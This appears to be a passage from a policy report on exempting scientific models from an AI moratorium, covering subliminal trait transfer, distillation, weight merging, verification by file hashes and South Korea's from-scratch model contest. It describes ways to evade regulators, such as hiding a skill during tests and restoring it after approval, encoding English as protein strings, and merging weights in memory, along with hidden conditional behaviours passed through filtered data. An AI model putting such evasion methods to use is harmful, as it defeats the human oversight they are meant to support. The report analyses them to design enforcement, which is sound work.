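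None of this makes a student model more capable, and a moratorium on general capability is not mainly about preferences. A hidden preference might still matter a great deal in a model that governments rely on, and the same method could presumably spread more harmful traits than a preference for cats. But if subliminal learning could transmit only preferences, an exemption for scientific models could leave it to other safety rules.

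### Transferring a skill

Dubiński and colleagues tried to transfer a skill that the student model lacked. They created a small network with 420 random weights that turns four input numbers into four output numbers. This mapping didn't exist before the experiment, so no model could have learned it from the internet. They trained a general Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on 50,000 examples until it could predict 92% of the variation in the outputs. That model then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions. The researchers filtered this text to remove digits and any words used in the original task.

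A student from the same base model trained on this material and copied the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens at each position, without any tokens that the filter would have removed. It could then predict 38% of the variation in the hidden network's outputs. A simple linear formula fitted to the real examples predicts 27%, so the student had learned something about the network beyond that. (Repeats with two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.)

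When a student trained on the teacher's text instead, it predicted 0%. It learned only the format of the answer, four numbers separated by commas, which the original model almost never used.

Training on text was enough to improve a skill that the student already partly had. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. The best students' counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for their teacher. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%, so the gain came from the teacher's training in counting. Feng and colleagues repeated this with a smaller Qwen model. Training all of a student's weights produced about half the gain of training with LoRA, so this effect isn't confined to LoRA either.

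Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a conditional behavior. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on lists of numbers answered 23.5% of questions with female names in French, and none of the questions with male names. Feng and colleagues found no transfer of this behavior when they trained all the weights.

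These results show that a teacher can pass a skill to a student through data that lack it, and that filtering the data doesn't reliably prevent this. They don't show that a randomly initialized network could gain general language ability from protein sequences. All these students started from the same general base model as their teachers, so a rule against copied general weights would already exclude them. The skills were narrow, the students did much worse than their teachers, and learning the new skill required access to the teacher's probabilities. For a student with its own random initialization, learning directly from the teacher's visible outputs is a much bigger concern than any hidden signal.

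### DeepSeek's distilled models

Most distillation of language models uses examples that show the skill. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six models distilled from its reasoning model R1. According to its report on R1, DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of the samples were worked solutions to reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions. The distilled models learned from R1's text, not its probabilities, as ether0 later did from R1's worked answers.

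On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% and R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of that size, without R1's solutions, and that model scored only 47.0%. Later models are far stronger, but the comparison still shows how much a student can gain from training on a good teacher model's solutions.

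It didn't take much computation either. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, training the 32-billion-parameter student took

6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP,

less than a sixth of the reporting level in the MIRI draft.

Unlike the owl preference, R1's reasoning passed easily to models from other families, because any model that can understand the written solutions can learn from them. The students could understand them because they were already general models, trained by Alibaba and Meta on trillions of tokens, which gave them English, basic mathematics and the ability to follow a long argument. A regulator therefore can't infer from DeepSeek's result what the same 800,000 samples would do for a network with random weights. That network would probably learn to produce text that looks like mathematics but is mostly wrong.

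### AI-written science and a random start

A randomly initialized network can learn language from enough AI-written text. In *TinyStories*, from 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained very small models from scratch on children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories of several paragraphs. They learned English grammar and some everyday reasoning entirely from other models' writing, but they were not general models, since the stories used the vocabulary of a small child.

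Scientific text covers much more than children's stories. A general model could write textbooks, laboratory plans, analysis code, referee reports, and long dialogues in which a student questions a chemist. All of this text would be scientific, and together it would teach language, programming, planning and conversation. A developer could ask the general model for whatever was missing. If an exemption for "scientific data" covered this material, a laboratory could train a small general model from random weights and call it a chemistry model.

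A 70-billion-parameter general model could write 200 billion tokens of such text for an 8-billion-parameter student. That is more than enough text by a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The student's training would stay just under the MIRI draft's reporting level, as it would with 200 billion protein tokens, and the teacher's computation probably wouldn't count.

The student would be weaker than its teacher, and developers can already download better models with 8 billion parameters. At this scale the main danger is that the exemption becomes a routine way to avoid declaring a general model. The danger would be greater if the exemption also raised the limit on computation, since a laboratory could then train a much larger student on trillions of AI-written tokens.

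Restricting training data to amino-acid sequences blocks this route as long as the sequences really describe proteins. But a developer could translate English into strings that look like proteins, because the twenty amino-acid letters make 400 different pairs, enough to give every letter, digit and punctuation mark its own pair. The 400 billion amino-acid tokens in the earlier example would hold about 33 billion words, and a model trained on them would learn English in encoded form. Inspectors could catch this fairly easily by comparing a sample of the sequences with known proteins, but not by checking that the files contain only the right letters.

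### AI-written text in public scientific data

A ban on training with any AI-written text would be nearly impossible to comply with. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated in 2025 that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They inferred this from a sudden rise in certain words that are common in chatbot writing. This method works for a large collection but can't reliably identify which abstracts are affected. A laboratory that trains on recent papers therefore can't remove the AI-written ones even if it tries, and an inspector can't check whether it tried.

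For text, a rule could allow only papers published before chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022. This would be easy to verify, but it would exclude several years of science, and more every year. It would also do little to limit general capability, because human-written papers also teach a model English and reasoning. Regulators have more reason to worry about how much prose and code a dataset contains than about who wrote it.

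Scientific databases raise a different problem because much of their AI-generated content is not text. The AlphaFold database contains more than 200 million protein structures predicted by a specialized model. Training on them means learning from a teacher that is not general, and a ban on all AI-generated data would badly damage structural biology for little gain in safety. For raw sequences from any year, a laboratory could show that a sequencing machine read them from an organism.

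A workable rule could depend on what the applicant did. If a laboratory, or a supplier it paid, used a general model to write, translate or rephrase training data, that model is a teacher and belongs in the lineage. A laboratory that collected public papers, some of whose authors had used chatbots, has no particular teacher to name. Those authors used many models for many purposes and usually edited the results, so the text is a poor way to transfer any one model's abilities to a new student.

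The rule would also have to cover models that select data. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, in which a model only chooses examples from an existing dataset. The developer gives the model a hidden instruction, such as to love owls, and keeps the pairs of preferred and rejected answers that the instruction makes it favour most. A student trained on those pairs can acquire the preference even though the model wrote none of them. Feng and colleagues tested only a love of owls, and used the same model for scoring and learning, but Dubiński and colleagues credit the researchers who introduced the method with also getting students to respond in a particular language. Ordinary filtering with a general model is common, as in *Deep Ignorance*, so it could be listed in a declaration without being forbidden.

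A percentage cap on AI-written text would be a poor substitute for these distinctions. Under a 1% cap, a laboratory with 400 billion training tokens could include 4 billion tokens from a general model, about as much as all of R1's samples for DeepSeek's students by the estimate above. If the laboratory requested that text from a teacher model, it could be enough to teach a model that already reads English how to reason. Incidental AI-written text scattered across public papers would be harmless at 1%, but a laboratory could not keep it that low.

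## Adding general abilities by merging weights

A developer can also add general ability after training by merging the model with a general one. In the last of the four histories of the protein model, the merge was a weighted average. Developers also use a more selective method, which adds only what a general model gained in one stage of its training. Both methods work best when the models descend from the same checkpoint, so how much a regulator needs to worry about them depends partly on the approved model's lineage.

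### The chat vector

Companies often release a language model in two versions. The base version only continues text. The chat version is a copy that the company has trained further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 2 base model from those of its chat version. They added the difference, which they call the chat vector, to a specialist: a copy of the base model that they had trained on another 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. At every position,

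new weight = specialist's weight + λ × (chat model's weight − base model's weight),

where λ sets how much of the difference to add. It was 1 in most of their experiments. The table works through two weights with invented numbers.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Chat model | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Chat − base | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Specialist | 0.90 | 0.10 |
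| New model, λ = 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| New model, λ = 0.5 | 0.915 | 0.07 |
| Plain average of specialist and chat model | 0.715 | −0.08 |

In this example, specialist training moved the two weights by +0.40 and +0.30. Adding the chat vector keeps both changes in full, while a plain average keeps half of each.

The usual way to make a specialist model useful in conversation is to fine-tune it on instructions and answers, so the team compared merging with this method. They asked their models 80 varied questions and had GPT-4 mark the answers out of ten.

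| Specialist | Fine-tuned | Chat vector instead | Fine-tuned, then chat vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's Traditional Chinese Llama 2 | 6.13 | 7.03 | 7.37 |
| Chinese-LLaMA, from another group | 7.58 | 7.07 | 7.86 |
| Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model built on Mistral 7B | 7.34 | 7.77 | not reported |
| A Korean Llama 2 | 4.15 | 6.08 | not reported |

For three of the four specialists, a subtraction and an addition did better than fine-tuning. The vector also seems to have carried an ability that the fine-tuning data lacked. Those data contained only single questions with single answers, but with the vector added, the model remembered a phrase from earlier in a conversation. A model that had started as Llama 2's chat version and then gone through the same Chinese training forgot the phrase. (This is one example conversation, so it's only an illustration.)

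In a separate test on English questions, a smaller specialist model fine-tuned in Chinese scored 1.64 out of ten. With the chat vector added instead of fine-tuning, the same model scored 7.04, not far below the original chat model's 7.91.

The method is less reliable than one would expect from the averages. With the full vector, only 20.9% of Chinese-LLaMA's answers to a set of safety questions were in Chinese, and it apparently switched to English for most of the rest. Halving the vector fixed the language problem but cut the score on the 80 questions from 7.07 to 4.61. A developer therefore has to try several values of λ. Huang and colleagues also used only automatic marking to evaluate the answers.

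A chat vector contains what chat training added to a model that could already read and write. The Chinese specialist kept that ability after training on 3.1 billion tokens of another human language. The protein model in the earlier example would have trained on about 130 times as many tokens, none of them human language. If that training had erased the English it inherited from a general ancestor, the vector would add conversational habits to a model that could no longer use language. If the training had only suppressed the English, the vector might help restore it, but nobody seems to have tried this.

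### Task arithmetic

The idea comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of an image model on each of eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite photographs, then subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to get what they call a task vector. When they added two task vectors to the original model, the result kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned copies' accuracy on average. With all eight added, it kept 91.2%.

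Their likely explanation is that the vectors point in nearly unrelated directions, so adding one hardly disturbs the changes made by another. Vectors from models fine-tuned at high learning rates combined less well, which is another reason to doubt that results from light fine-tuning carry over to a long training run on protein data.

The method also works on models trained by people outside the team. For four text tasks, the team found 427 compatible checkpoints on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and tried adding a task vector from each. The best choices raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. The gain is tiny, but the team didn't need the data used to train those models or any further training.

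Subtracting a task vector removes a skill. In the largest image model, subtraction cut average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a general image test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Anyone who keeps the vector can restore the skill by adding it back. A dishonest applicant could therefore subtract a general skill such as programming before the regulator's tests and restore it after approval, without any training in between. Ilharco and colleagues tested much narrower skills than programming, so their results suggest this attack is possible but don't demonstrate it. Still, it takes so little compute that a regulator should expect someone to try it.

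### BioMistral and AstroSage

Scientists already merge specialist models with general ones for ordinary reasons. In *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Mistral 7B Instruct, a general chat model, on medical research papers. They then merged the result with the original chat model, giving each an equal share. The best of their three merging methods, spherical interpolation, follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

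| Medical question sets (% correct) | BioMistral before merging | Mistral 7B Instruct | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, on research abstracts | 37.6 | 72.2 | 68.1 |
| Average of the other nine | 51.7 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Average of all ten | 50.3 | 51.2 | 55.4 |

More than half of the overall gain comes from PubMedQA. BioMistral had done badly there, probably because it chose some of the three possible answers too often. Ordinary fine-tuning also fixed this problem, raising the unmerged model to 77.5%. But merging did more than fix this problem, since the merged model also had a higher average score than both parents on the other nine sets. However, merged models were generally worse at estimating how likely their own answers were to be right.

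In this case the specialist had been trained from the same general model it was merged with, so the merge moved its weights halfway back to where they started. Anyone can do the same with a specialist that began as a public general model. All ten tests are medical, however, so they don't measure how much general ability the merge restored.

AstroSage, an astronomy assistant, provides better evidence on that point. In *AstroMLab 3*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 3.3 billion tokens of astronomy papers, encyclopedia articles and textbooks, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers. At that stage it scored below Meta's chat version of Llama on five of six tests of general skills such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The team then merged the two models, giving the specialist 75% of the weight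 and Meta's chat model 25%. The merged model regained much of the lost performance, though it still followed instructions noticeably less well than Meta's chat model.

The finished model answered 80.9% of a set of astronomy questions correctly, compared with 72.9% for the Llama model it started from. Merging the specialist with Meta's chat model had improved the astronomy score, and the team tested whether the chat model had added astronomical knowledge or only skill at answering questions. They fine-tuned an unmerged copy of the specialist on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the same format. This copy scored almost the same as the merged model when it had to answer in that format, which suggests that the merge had added a general skill at answering questions.

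*AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor with 70 billion parameters. The final merge gave 15% of the weight to Meta's chat model. The result scored 89.0% on a revised set of the astronomy questions, compared with 82.5% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 of that size, although most of this gain presumably came from the astronomy training.

Merging was the last step in building both AstroSage models. A declaration covering only the team's training runs could therefore be complete and accurate without mentioning Meta's chat model. The laboratory would have to declare the merge separately.

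### Why separately trained models don't average

All these merges joined models that came from one checkpoint. Ilharco and colleagues point out that every experiment in their paper did so too. To see why this matters, take a network with one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the output is the sum of the two units:

output = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x).

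With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the network removes the minus sign from any negative number and leaves other numbers unchanged. If x is −3, the first unit gives 0, the second gives 3, and the output is 3. A second network with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1 does the same, with the two units in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both weights zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

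Real networks have far more units to reorder. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculates that even a simple network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent arrangements. Training from random weights reaches one of them more or less by chance. If two laboratories train identical networks on identical data from different random starts, they will almost certainly get different arrangements, and averaging the weights directly will combine unrelated units.

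Fine-tuning normally doesn't rearrange a model's units. If a unit in Llama's base model responds to questions, the unit in the same position in the chat version and in AstroSage probably does something similar. That is why it makes sense to subtract and add the models' weights position by position.

### Lining up the units

Ainsworth and colleagues tried to solve the problem by reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Their fastest method works through the layers in random order. For each layer, it finds the ordering of the second network's units that makes its weights most similar to the first network's, given the current ordering of the neighbouring layers. It repeats this until the similarity stops improving. The method takes seconds to a few minutes and requires no training data.

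They measured success by the barrier between two networks:

barrier = the highest error on the straight line between them − the average of their two errors.

A barrier of zero means that no mixture of two networks does worse than they do on average. After reordering, the barrier disappeared for small networks that read handwritten digits. It also disappeared for very wide networks that classify small photographs, but not for networks of ordinary width on the same task. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, the barrier shrank by 67% but remained. *BUMP* (2026) notes that the original method needed networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal, and that other researchers later extended it to more kinds of network.

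Independently trained language models can sometimes be averaged, but they are harder to match because they have other symmetries besides the order of their units. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for more of these symmetries and found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models. This was the first such result for transformers, the design that nearly all language models use, though GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends matching to networks that send each token through only some of their parts, a design common in large models.

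But a low barrier between two models that do the same job only means that their average does that job too. Adding English to a protein model requires the merged network to keep two different sets of abilities. Ainsworth and colleagues came closest to testing this when they merged two networks, each trained mostly on photographs from a different half of the same 100 kinds of object. The merged network had a lower loss (the error measure used in training) on the full set than either parent, but did not classify more pictures correctly. It also did worse than combining the two parents' answers. A protein model and a language model have much less in common than these two networks did.

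Other researchers try to move a task vector between models that began from different starting weights. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders a vector from one pretrained model so that it fits another, with good gains on two language tasks. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) has the same goal, and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) covers models whose layers also differ in width. This work would be useful to a developer who wanted to put one company's chat vector into another company's language model.

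Merging weights would be much less useful for a protein model that started from random weights. The receiving models in this research have already learned the general subject, and the added vector only adapts them to a task within it. A protein model hasn't learned English, so a chat vector would have no language ability to adapt. Its developer would have to transfer the entire language model, which is a much bigger job than anything in these papers.

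*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (November 2026) studies merged networks in which the two original models' computations run almost independently inside one set of weights. This approach may eventually matter more for exemptions. If it worked for a large protein model and a large language model, neither would need to contain any knowledge of the other's subject.

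### What a from-scratch rule would block

For now, a rule requiring random starting weights would, as a side effect, block most merges that take little compute. Llama's chat vector would be useless to a protein model that started from random weights, because the vector's numbers correspond to Llama's arrangement of units, and adding it would probably just damage the protein model. A rule against general-purpose ancestors would give the same protection without excluding DNA models such as Evo 1.5.

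A student trained from random weights has this protection even if its teacher was a general model, because distillation copies the teacher's outputs but not the arrangement of its units. This is another reason to treat copied weights more strictly than distillation.

A developer probably could not get around the rule by using the same random seed as a general model. In the successful merges that Ilharco and colleagues cite, the networks shared part of their training as well as their random initialization.

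The protection could weaken quickly if weight-alignment methods improve, and a treaty meant to last for decades should not depend on it. A regulator could check it every year with a simple experiment that trains a small protein model from random weights, tries the best published methods for merging it with a language model of the same design, and tests the merged model on both protein prediction and English. As long as every attempt fails, the rule on starting weights still provides this extra protection.

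No rule about starting weights can stop a developer from putting two complete models into one product. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) includes mixture-of-experts designs in its survey of merging methods. In the crudest version, a small program sends English to the language model and amino-acid sequences to the protein model. This works whatever the models' histories, but it gives the user little more than running the two side by side, which the MIRI draft would allow anyway. Merging models descended from one checkpoint is more worrying because their abilities can reinforce each other, as they seem to have done in the merged BioMistral.

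### Changes after approval

A regulator's test results no longer apply once somebody merges the approved weights with another model. Ainsworth and colleagues recommend a thorough audit of any merged model before deployment, although their concern was bias and forgotten examples rather than treaty compliance. An exemption could build on that advice by requiring new approval for any merged model.

To enforce the duty, inspectors would first have to detect that the weights had changed. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, or file fingerprint, which is a short string that a standard program computes from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The regulator would publish the approved file's hash, and anyone with a copy could check it within minutes.

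A mismatched fingerprint shows only that the file has changed, and many changes are harmless. De Haan and colleagues released the smaller AstroSage in two file formats, which would have different fingerprints despite holding the same weights. Developers also quantize models, rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. When Labrak and colleagues rounded BioMistral to 8 bits per weight, its average score fell only from 50.3 to 50.0. Two 4-bit methods raised the score by about 1.5 points, and a third lowered it by 3.4. If every mismatch triggered a full review, inspectors would spend most of their time on conversions like these.

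Inspectors could avoid much of this work by repeating the conversion. The developer would name the method and settings, and the inspector would apply them to the registered weights and check that the fingerprints match. An honestly declared merge could be verified the same way by anyone with both parent files and the recipe. Some recipes discard part of the changes at random, so the developer would also have to supply the random seed. A regulator could then approve format changes and rounding automatically, perhaps with a short test for the coarsest rounding, and reserve full reviews for merges and further training. Labrak and colleagues promise to release any modified BioMistral under a new version number, so some developers already accept part of the record-keeping.

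The fingerprint of the file on disk can also match the approved one while a different model is running. After loading the approved file, a program can add the chat vector in memory, with only one addition per weight. The owner would keep the vector in a separate file that the approval never covered. Inspectors would have to fingerprint the weights in the memory of the machines that serve the model, or control all the software that loads them. A customer who reaches the model over the internet sees only its answers and can't check the fingerprint.

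An inspector also couldn't use a fingerprint to work out what an unfamiliar file contains. If somebody releases a merged model under a new name, its fingerprint won't be in the register. To identify the model's parents, the inspector would have to compare the weights themselves.

Re-approval is weakest when the developer publishes the weights. Thousands of people could download an approved protein model, and a regulator can't make all of them report what they do with it. The regulator therefore has to consider likely merges before approving a model that will be openly released.

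Inspectors could attempt the merges themselves. If the applicant's model descends from Llama, they can add the public chat vector, average the model with its ancestor in several proportions, and test each result for general ability. They would also have many public models to merge. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used 12 publicly available fine-tuned models for each of four Llama and Qwen base models. These tests would take far less computation than a relearning test because they require no training.

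A successful merge would be good grounds for refusing the exemption, since any user could repeat it. A failed merge would be weaker grounds for granting it, because the results depend so much on the method and proportions used. Chinese-LLaMA lost more than two points out of ten when Huang and colleagues halved λ. Of the three methods Labrak and colleagues tried, one improved BioMistral's average by less than a point and another improved it by five. Inspectors would therefore need to try several methods and proportions, and still run the relearning test for abilities that a merge fails to bring back.

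## South Korea's contest for models trained from scratch

South Korea has already enforced a rule about starting weights, for reasons that had little to do with safety. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT invited teams to join its Independent AI Foundation Model project, which gives Korean companies chips and data to build large general models. The models were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the latest foreign models, and an official described the aim as technological sovereignty, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*. The ministry planned to reduce the number of teams every six months. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, part of one of the country's biggest internet companies, because its model contained weights from a Chinese model.

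### The definition before the disputes

The ministry defined an independent model in the project notice, well before anyone accused a team of copying. Digital Today quotes the definition as "a domestically developed model that carries out everything from model design to pre-training", as opposed to a derivative made by fine-tuning an overseas model. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reported that the ministry was already describing the first five teams as starting "from scratch" when it picked them in August 2025.

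Under this definition, a foreign model that a company downloads and fine-tunes is clearly a derivative. But developers often assemble a large model from several networks, and it's unclear from the quoted wording whether "everything" includes each of them. The ministry says that its guidelines gave examples and that it explained the concept at information sessions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

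The ministry gave a more exact condition when it explained its January decision. A team may use open-source material, but it must initialize the weights and train them itself. So the principle came before the disputes, but the public learned only afterwards how the ministry would apply it to a model with borrowed parts.

### Weights, architecture and code

The teams showed their models in Seoul on 30 December 2025, and within days critics had accused three of them of copying from Chinese models. The accusations concerned different kinds of copying. A model's architecture sets the number of layers, their width and how they connect. The code is the program that builds the network and trains or runs it. Neither contains anything a model has learned, so only copying the weights passes on its abilities.

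| Team and model | Alleged source | Weights | Architecture | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstage, Solar Open | GLM-4.5-Air | Accuser withdrew the claim | Similar design | Some overlap |
| Naver Cloud, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think | Qwen | Copied in the encoders | Came with the encoders | Not the main issue |
| SK Telecom, A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3 | No copying shown | Some similar features | Overlap in the code that runs the model |

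The accusation against Upstage, a start-up, was the most serious, because it concerned the whole model. On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another Korean start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had made Solar Open by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, a general model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence was that certain normalization weights, which rescale the signals between layers, were very similar in the two models. These weights are a tiny fraction of the total, and they tend to look alike in unrelated models because most of them are positive and of similar size. (Two unrelated sets that each vary by 10% around a positive average score about 0.99 out of 1 on the usual measure of similarity.)

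Upstage held a public session the next day and showed its training logs and checkpoints. Ko later apologized. Such records can help show whether a model was trained from scratch. A random network with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens starts with an error of about 12, the natural logarithm of 150,000, whereas a copy of a trained model would normally start far lower. But Upstage had written the logs itself, so a suspicious inspector would still want to re-run part of the training.

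Critics questioned SK Telecom, a telephone company, mainly because the code published with its model A.X K1 resembled code for DeepSeek-V3. SK Telecom replied that the overlap was in the program for running the finished model, and that it had trained the weights from scratch. The models' sizes give this some support. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, so SK Telecom couldn't have loaded DeepSeek-V3's weights unchanged. But it could have cut the model down first, so the training logs were better evidence than the sizes.

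Naver's case did involve copied weights. Its model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family. A vision encoder is a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the language model then processes much as it processes words. Naver had disclosed in its technical report that its vision and audio encoders used open models' weights unchanged, so nobody had to prove the copying.

### The January decision

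The ministry announced its decision on 15 January. Each team could earn up to 40 points on benchmarks, 35 from a panel of ten outside experts and 25 from users. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The scores alone would have eliminated only NC AI. The ministry also eliminated Naver for failing the independence condition, and advanced LG, SK Telecom and Upstage to the second round.

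Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who presented the results, said that a team using an open model should have made demonstrable efforts to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with its own data. Reports differ on what Naver did. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* reports that the ministry said Naver developed its entry by fine-tuning overseas models. In the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Ryu objects only to the encoders. The transcript is the better evidence, and by its account Naver lost its place because of one part of its model.

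The evaluators also criticised Upstage and SK Telecom for failing to credit open-source work properly. Ryu called this an ethical shortcoming, not a technical defect that would decide whether a team passed. The ministry therefore tolerated borrowed architecture and code, subject to licences and credit, but not weights reused unchanged.

Naver accepted the decision and said it would not reapply. NC AI and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, also declined to compete for the open spot. One industry insider told Korea JoongAng Daily that many companies saw limited returns relative to the risks.

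### Independence and general capability

Academics disagreed about how much training from scratch should matter. In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University says that a national model must not carry a risk of technological dependence, and that the ministry's judgement was predictable. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University thinks the test should be who has the right to modify and operate the model. If a Korean company can do both without permission, he sees no need to require training from scratch.

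Kyung-jeon Lee's objection is a good one for a contest about independence, but it wouldn't apply to a safety rule. A permissive licence gives a developer control over Qwen's weights but doesn't remove any of Qwen's capabilities. A moratorium would therefore have to treat a model built from openly licensed weights the same as one built from stolen weights.

The nationality of a model's ancestor shouldn't matter to a moratorium. A protein model initialized from LG's general model would be entirely Korean but could still inherit that model's language and reasoning abilities. A protein model initialized from Evo 2, an American DNA model, would fail a test of national independence even though it would have no apparent text model in its ancestry. The contest's successful entries are general models, some with hundreds of billions of parameters, so passing the Korean test is not evidence that a model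 is narrow.

The ministry's experience is therefore useful mainly as evidence about enforcement. The ministry had to decide what counts as copying, what records to ask for, and how to treat applicants who gave problematic answers. An exemption would raise the same questions.

### One borrowed encoder

Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played only a small part. The second claim is probably right in terms of size, since vision encoders of this kind usually have well under a billion parameters, which would be about 2% of a 32-billion-parameter model. The ministry still disqualified the whole model and did not ask Naver to replace the encoder and try again in the same round.

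Such strictness makes sense in a contest to find out which company can train every part of a model. For a safety rule, the size of a borrowed component is a poor measure of danger. Two per cent of A.X K1 would be about 10 billion parameters, enough for a complete general language model, while a vision encoder of half a billion parameters can't hold a conversation by itself. A protein model with a borrowed encoder for microscope images might deserve an exemption, but one with a small borrowed chatbot would not, whatever the chatbot's share of the weights.

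An exemption could allow an applicant to remove the component and submit the rest of the model. This would not always remove everything the model inherited, because the remaining parts may have trained on the encoder's output. Naver's language model, for example, had to learn to interpret the output of the Qwen encoder. It probably learned something about pictures from this, but is unlikely to have learned general reasoning. A regulator would need to know when the developer attached the component and which weights changed afterwards.

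Ryu gave two explanations that imply different rules. He said that a team must reset borrowed weights completely. He also said that external encoders are common in development and that the problem here was using them frozen, meaning that training left them unchanged. A team that fine-tuned the Qwen encoder would fail under the first rule but might pass under the second, or at least score better, since the ministry planned to vary scores by how much of the training a team did itself.

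A safety regulator should prefer the first rule. It would be odd to reward light fine-tuning, since the relearning experiments suggest that it often leaves a model's old abilities in place. A frozen component is also easier to identify, because an inspector can check that its weights exactly match a public file. Once a developer has adjusted the component, the inspector needs statistical tests to recognise it.

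### Who had to prove what

In the formal evaluation, the teams had to show that they had trained their own models. They submitted technical reports and training logs, which the ten experts reviewed. Ryu said that every team's report except Naver's met the requirements on design and training. The ministry could demand these records because it was offering chips and data to this year's successful applicants. A laboratory under a moratorium would similarly need something from the government, namely permission to train.

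In the public dispute over Solar Open, Ko made a claim based on weights that anyone could download, and Upstage had to disprove it in front of the press. Upstage could do so within a day because it had kept its checkpoints and logs. An honest laboratory that had deleted its early checkpoints to save disk space would have struggled to do the same, so an exemption would have to specify, before training starts, which records developers must keep.

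Some critics complained that the government stood by while the companies argued. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon answered that the experts were still evaluating the models at the time, Digital Today reported. He had a point, since an official opinion in the first days could have prejudiced the result. But a regulator that stays silent leaves the question to whoever produces a similarity score first, and in the Upstage case the first score to circulate was misleading.

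Naver's explanation arrived after the evaluation had begun, and the ministry disregarded it. Ryu added that, as far as he knew, the company had never asked beforehand whether it could use the encoders. A deadline like this is reasonable for an applicant's own evidence, since otherwise no decision would be final, but it would be dangerous to apply it to evidence against an applicant. If somebody discovers a year after approval that a protein model was derived from a chatbot, the regulator needs to be able to reopen the case.

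Naver also lost its place partly because it disclosed the encoders in its report. If it hadn't, outsiders could still have compared its published weights with Qwen's, but they couldn't do this for a laboratory that keeps its weights private. To keep applicants honest, an exemption would need much harsher penalties for undisclosed borrowing than for disclosed borrowing, and perhaps advance rulings for anyone who asks.

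### Text from other models

Ryu said that teams should train their models themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Distillation would fit that description rather well, because a student model learns from a teacher without repeating the teacher's pretraining. The criteria, as Digital Today and Inven Global report them, cover design, weights, the team's ability to obtain and process data, licences and credit, but don't mention text written by other models.

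Upstage's Solar Open shows this gap in practice. Its technical report describes synthesizing 4.5 trillion tokens of data for a training programme of about 20 trillion. The models that generated this text were Solar Open's teachers in the sense used here. The ministry passed Upstage after checking that it had designed the model and trained the weights, but those checks could not identify the teachers. There doesn't seem to have been a rule about teachers for Upstage to break.

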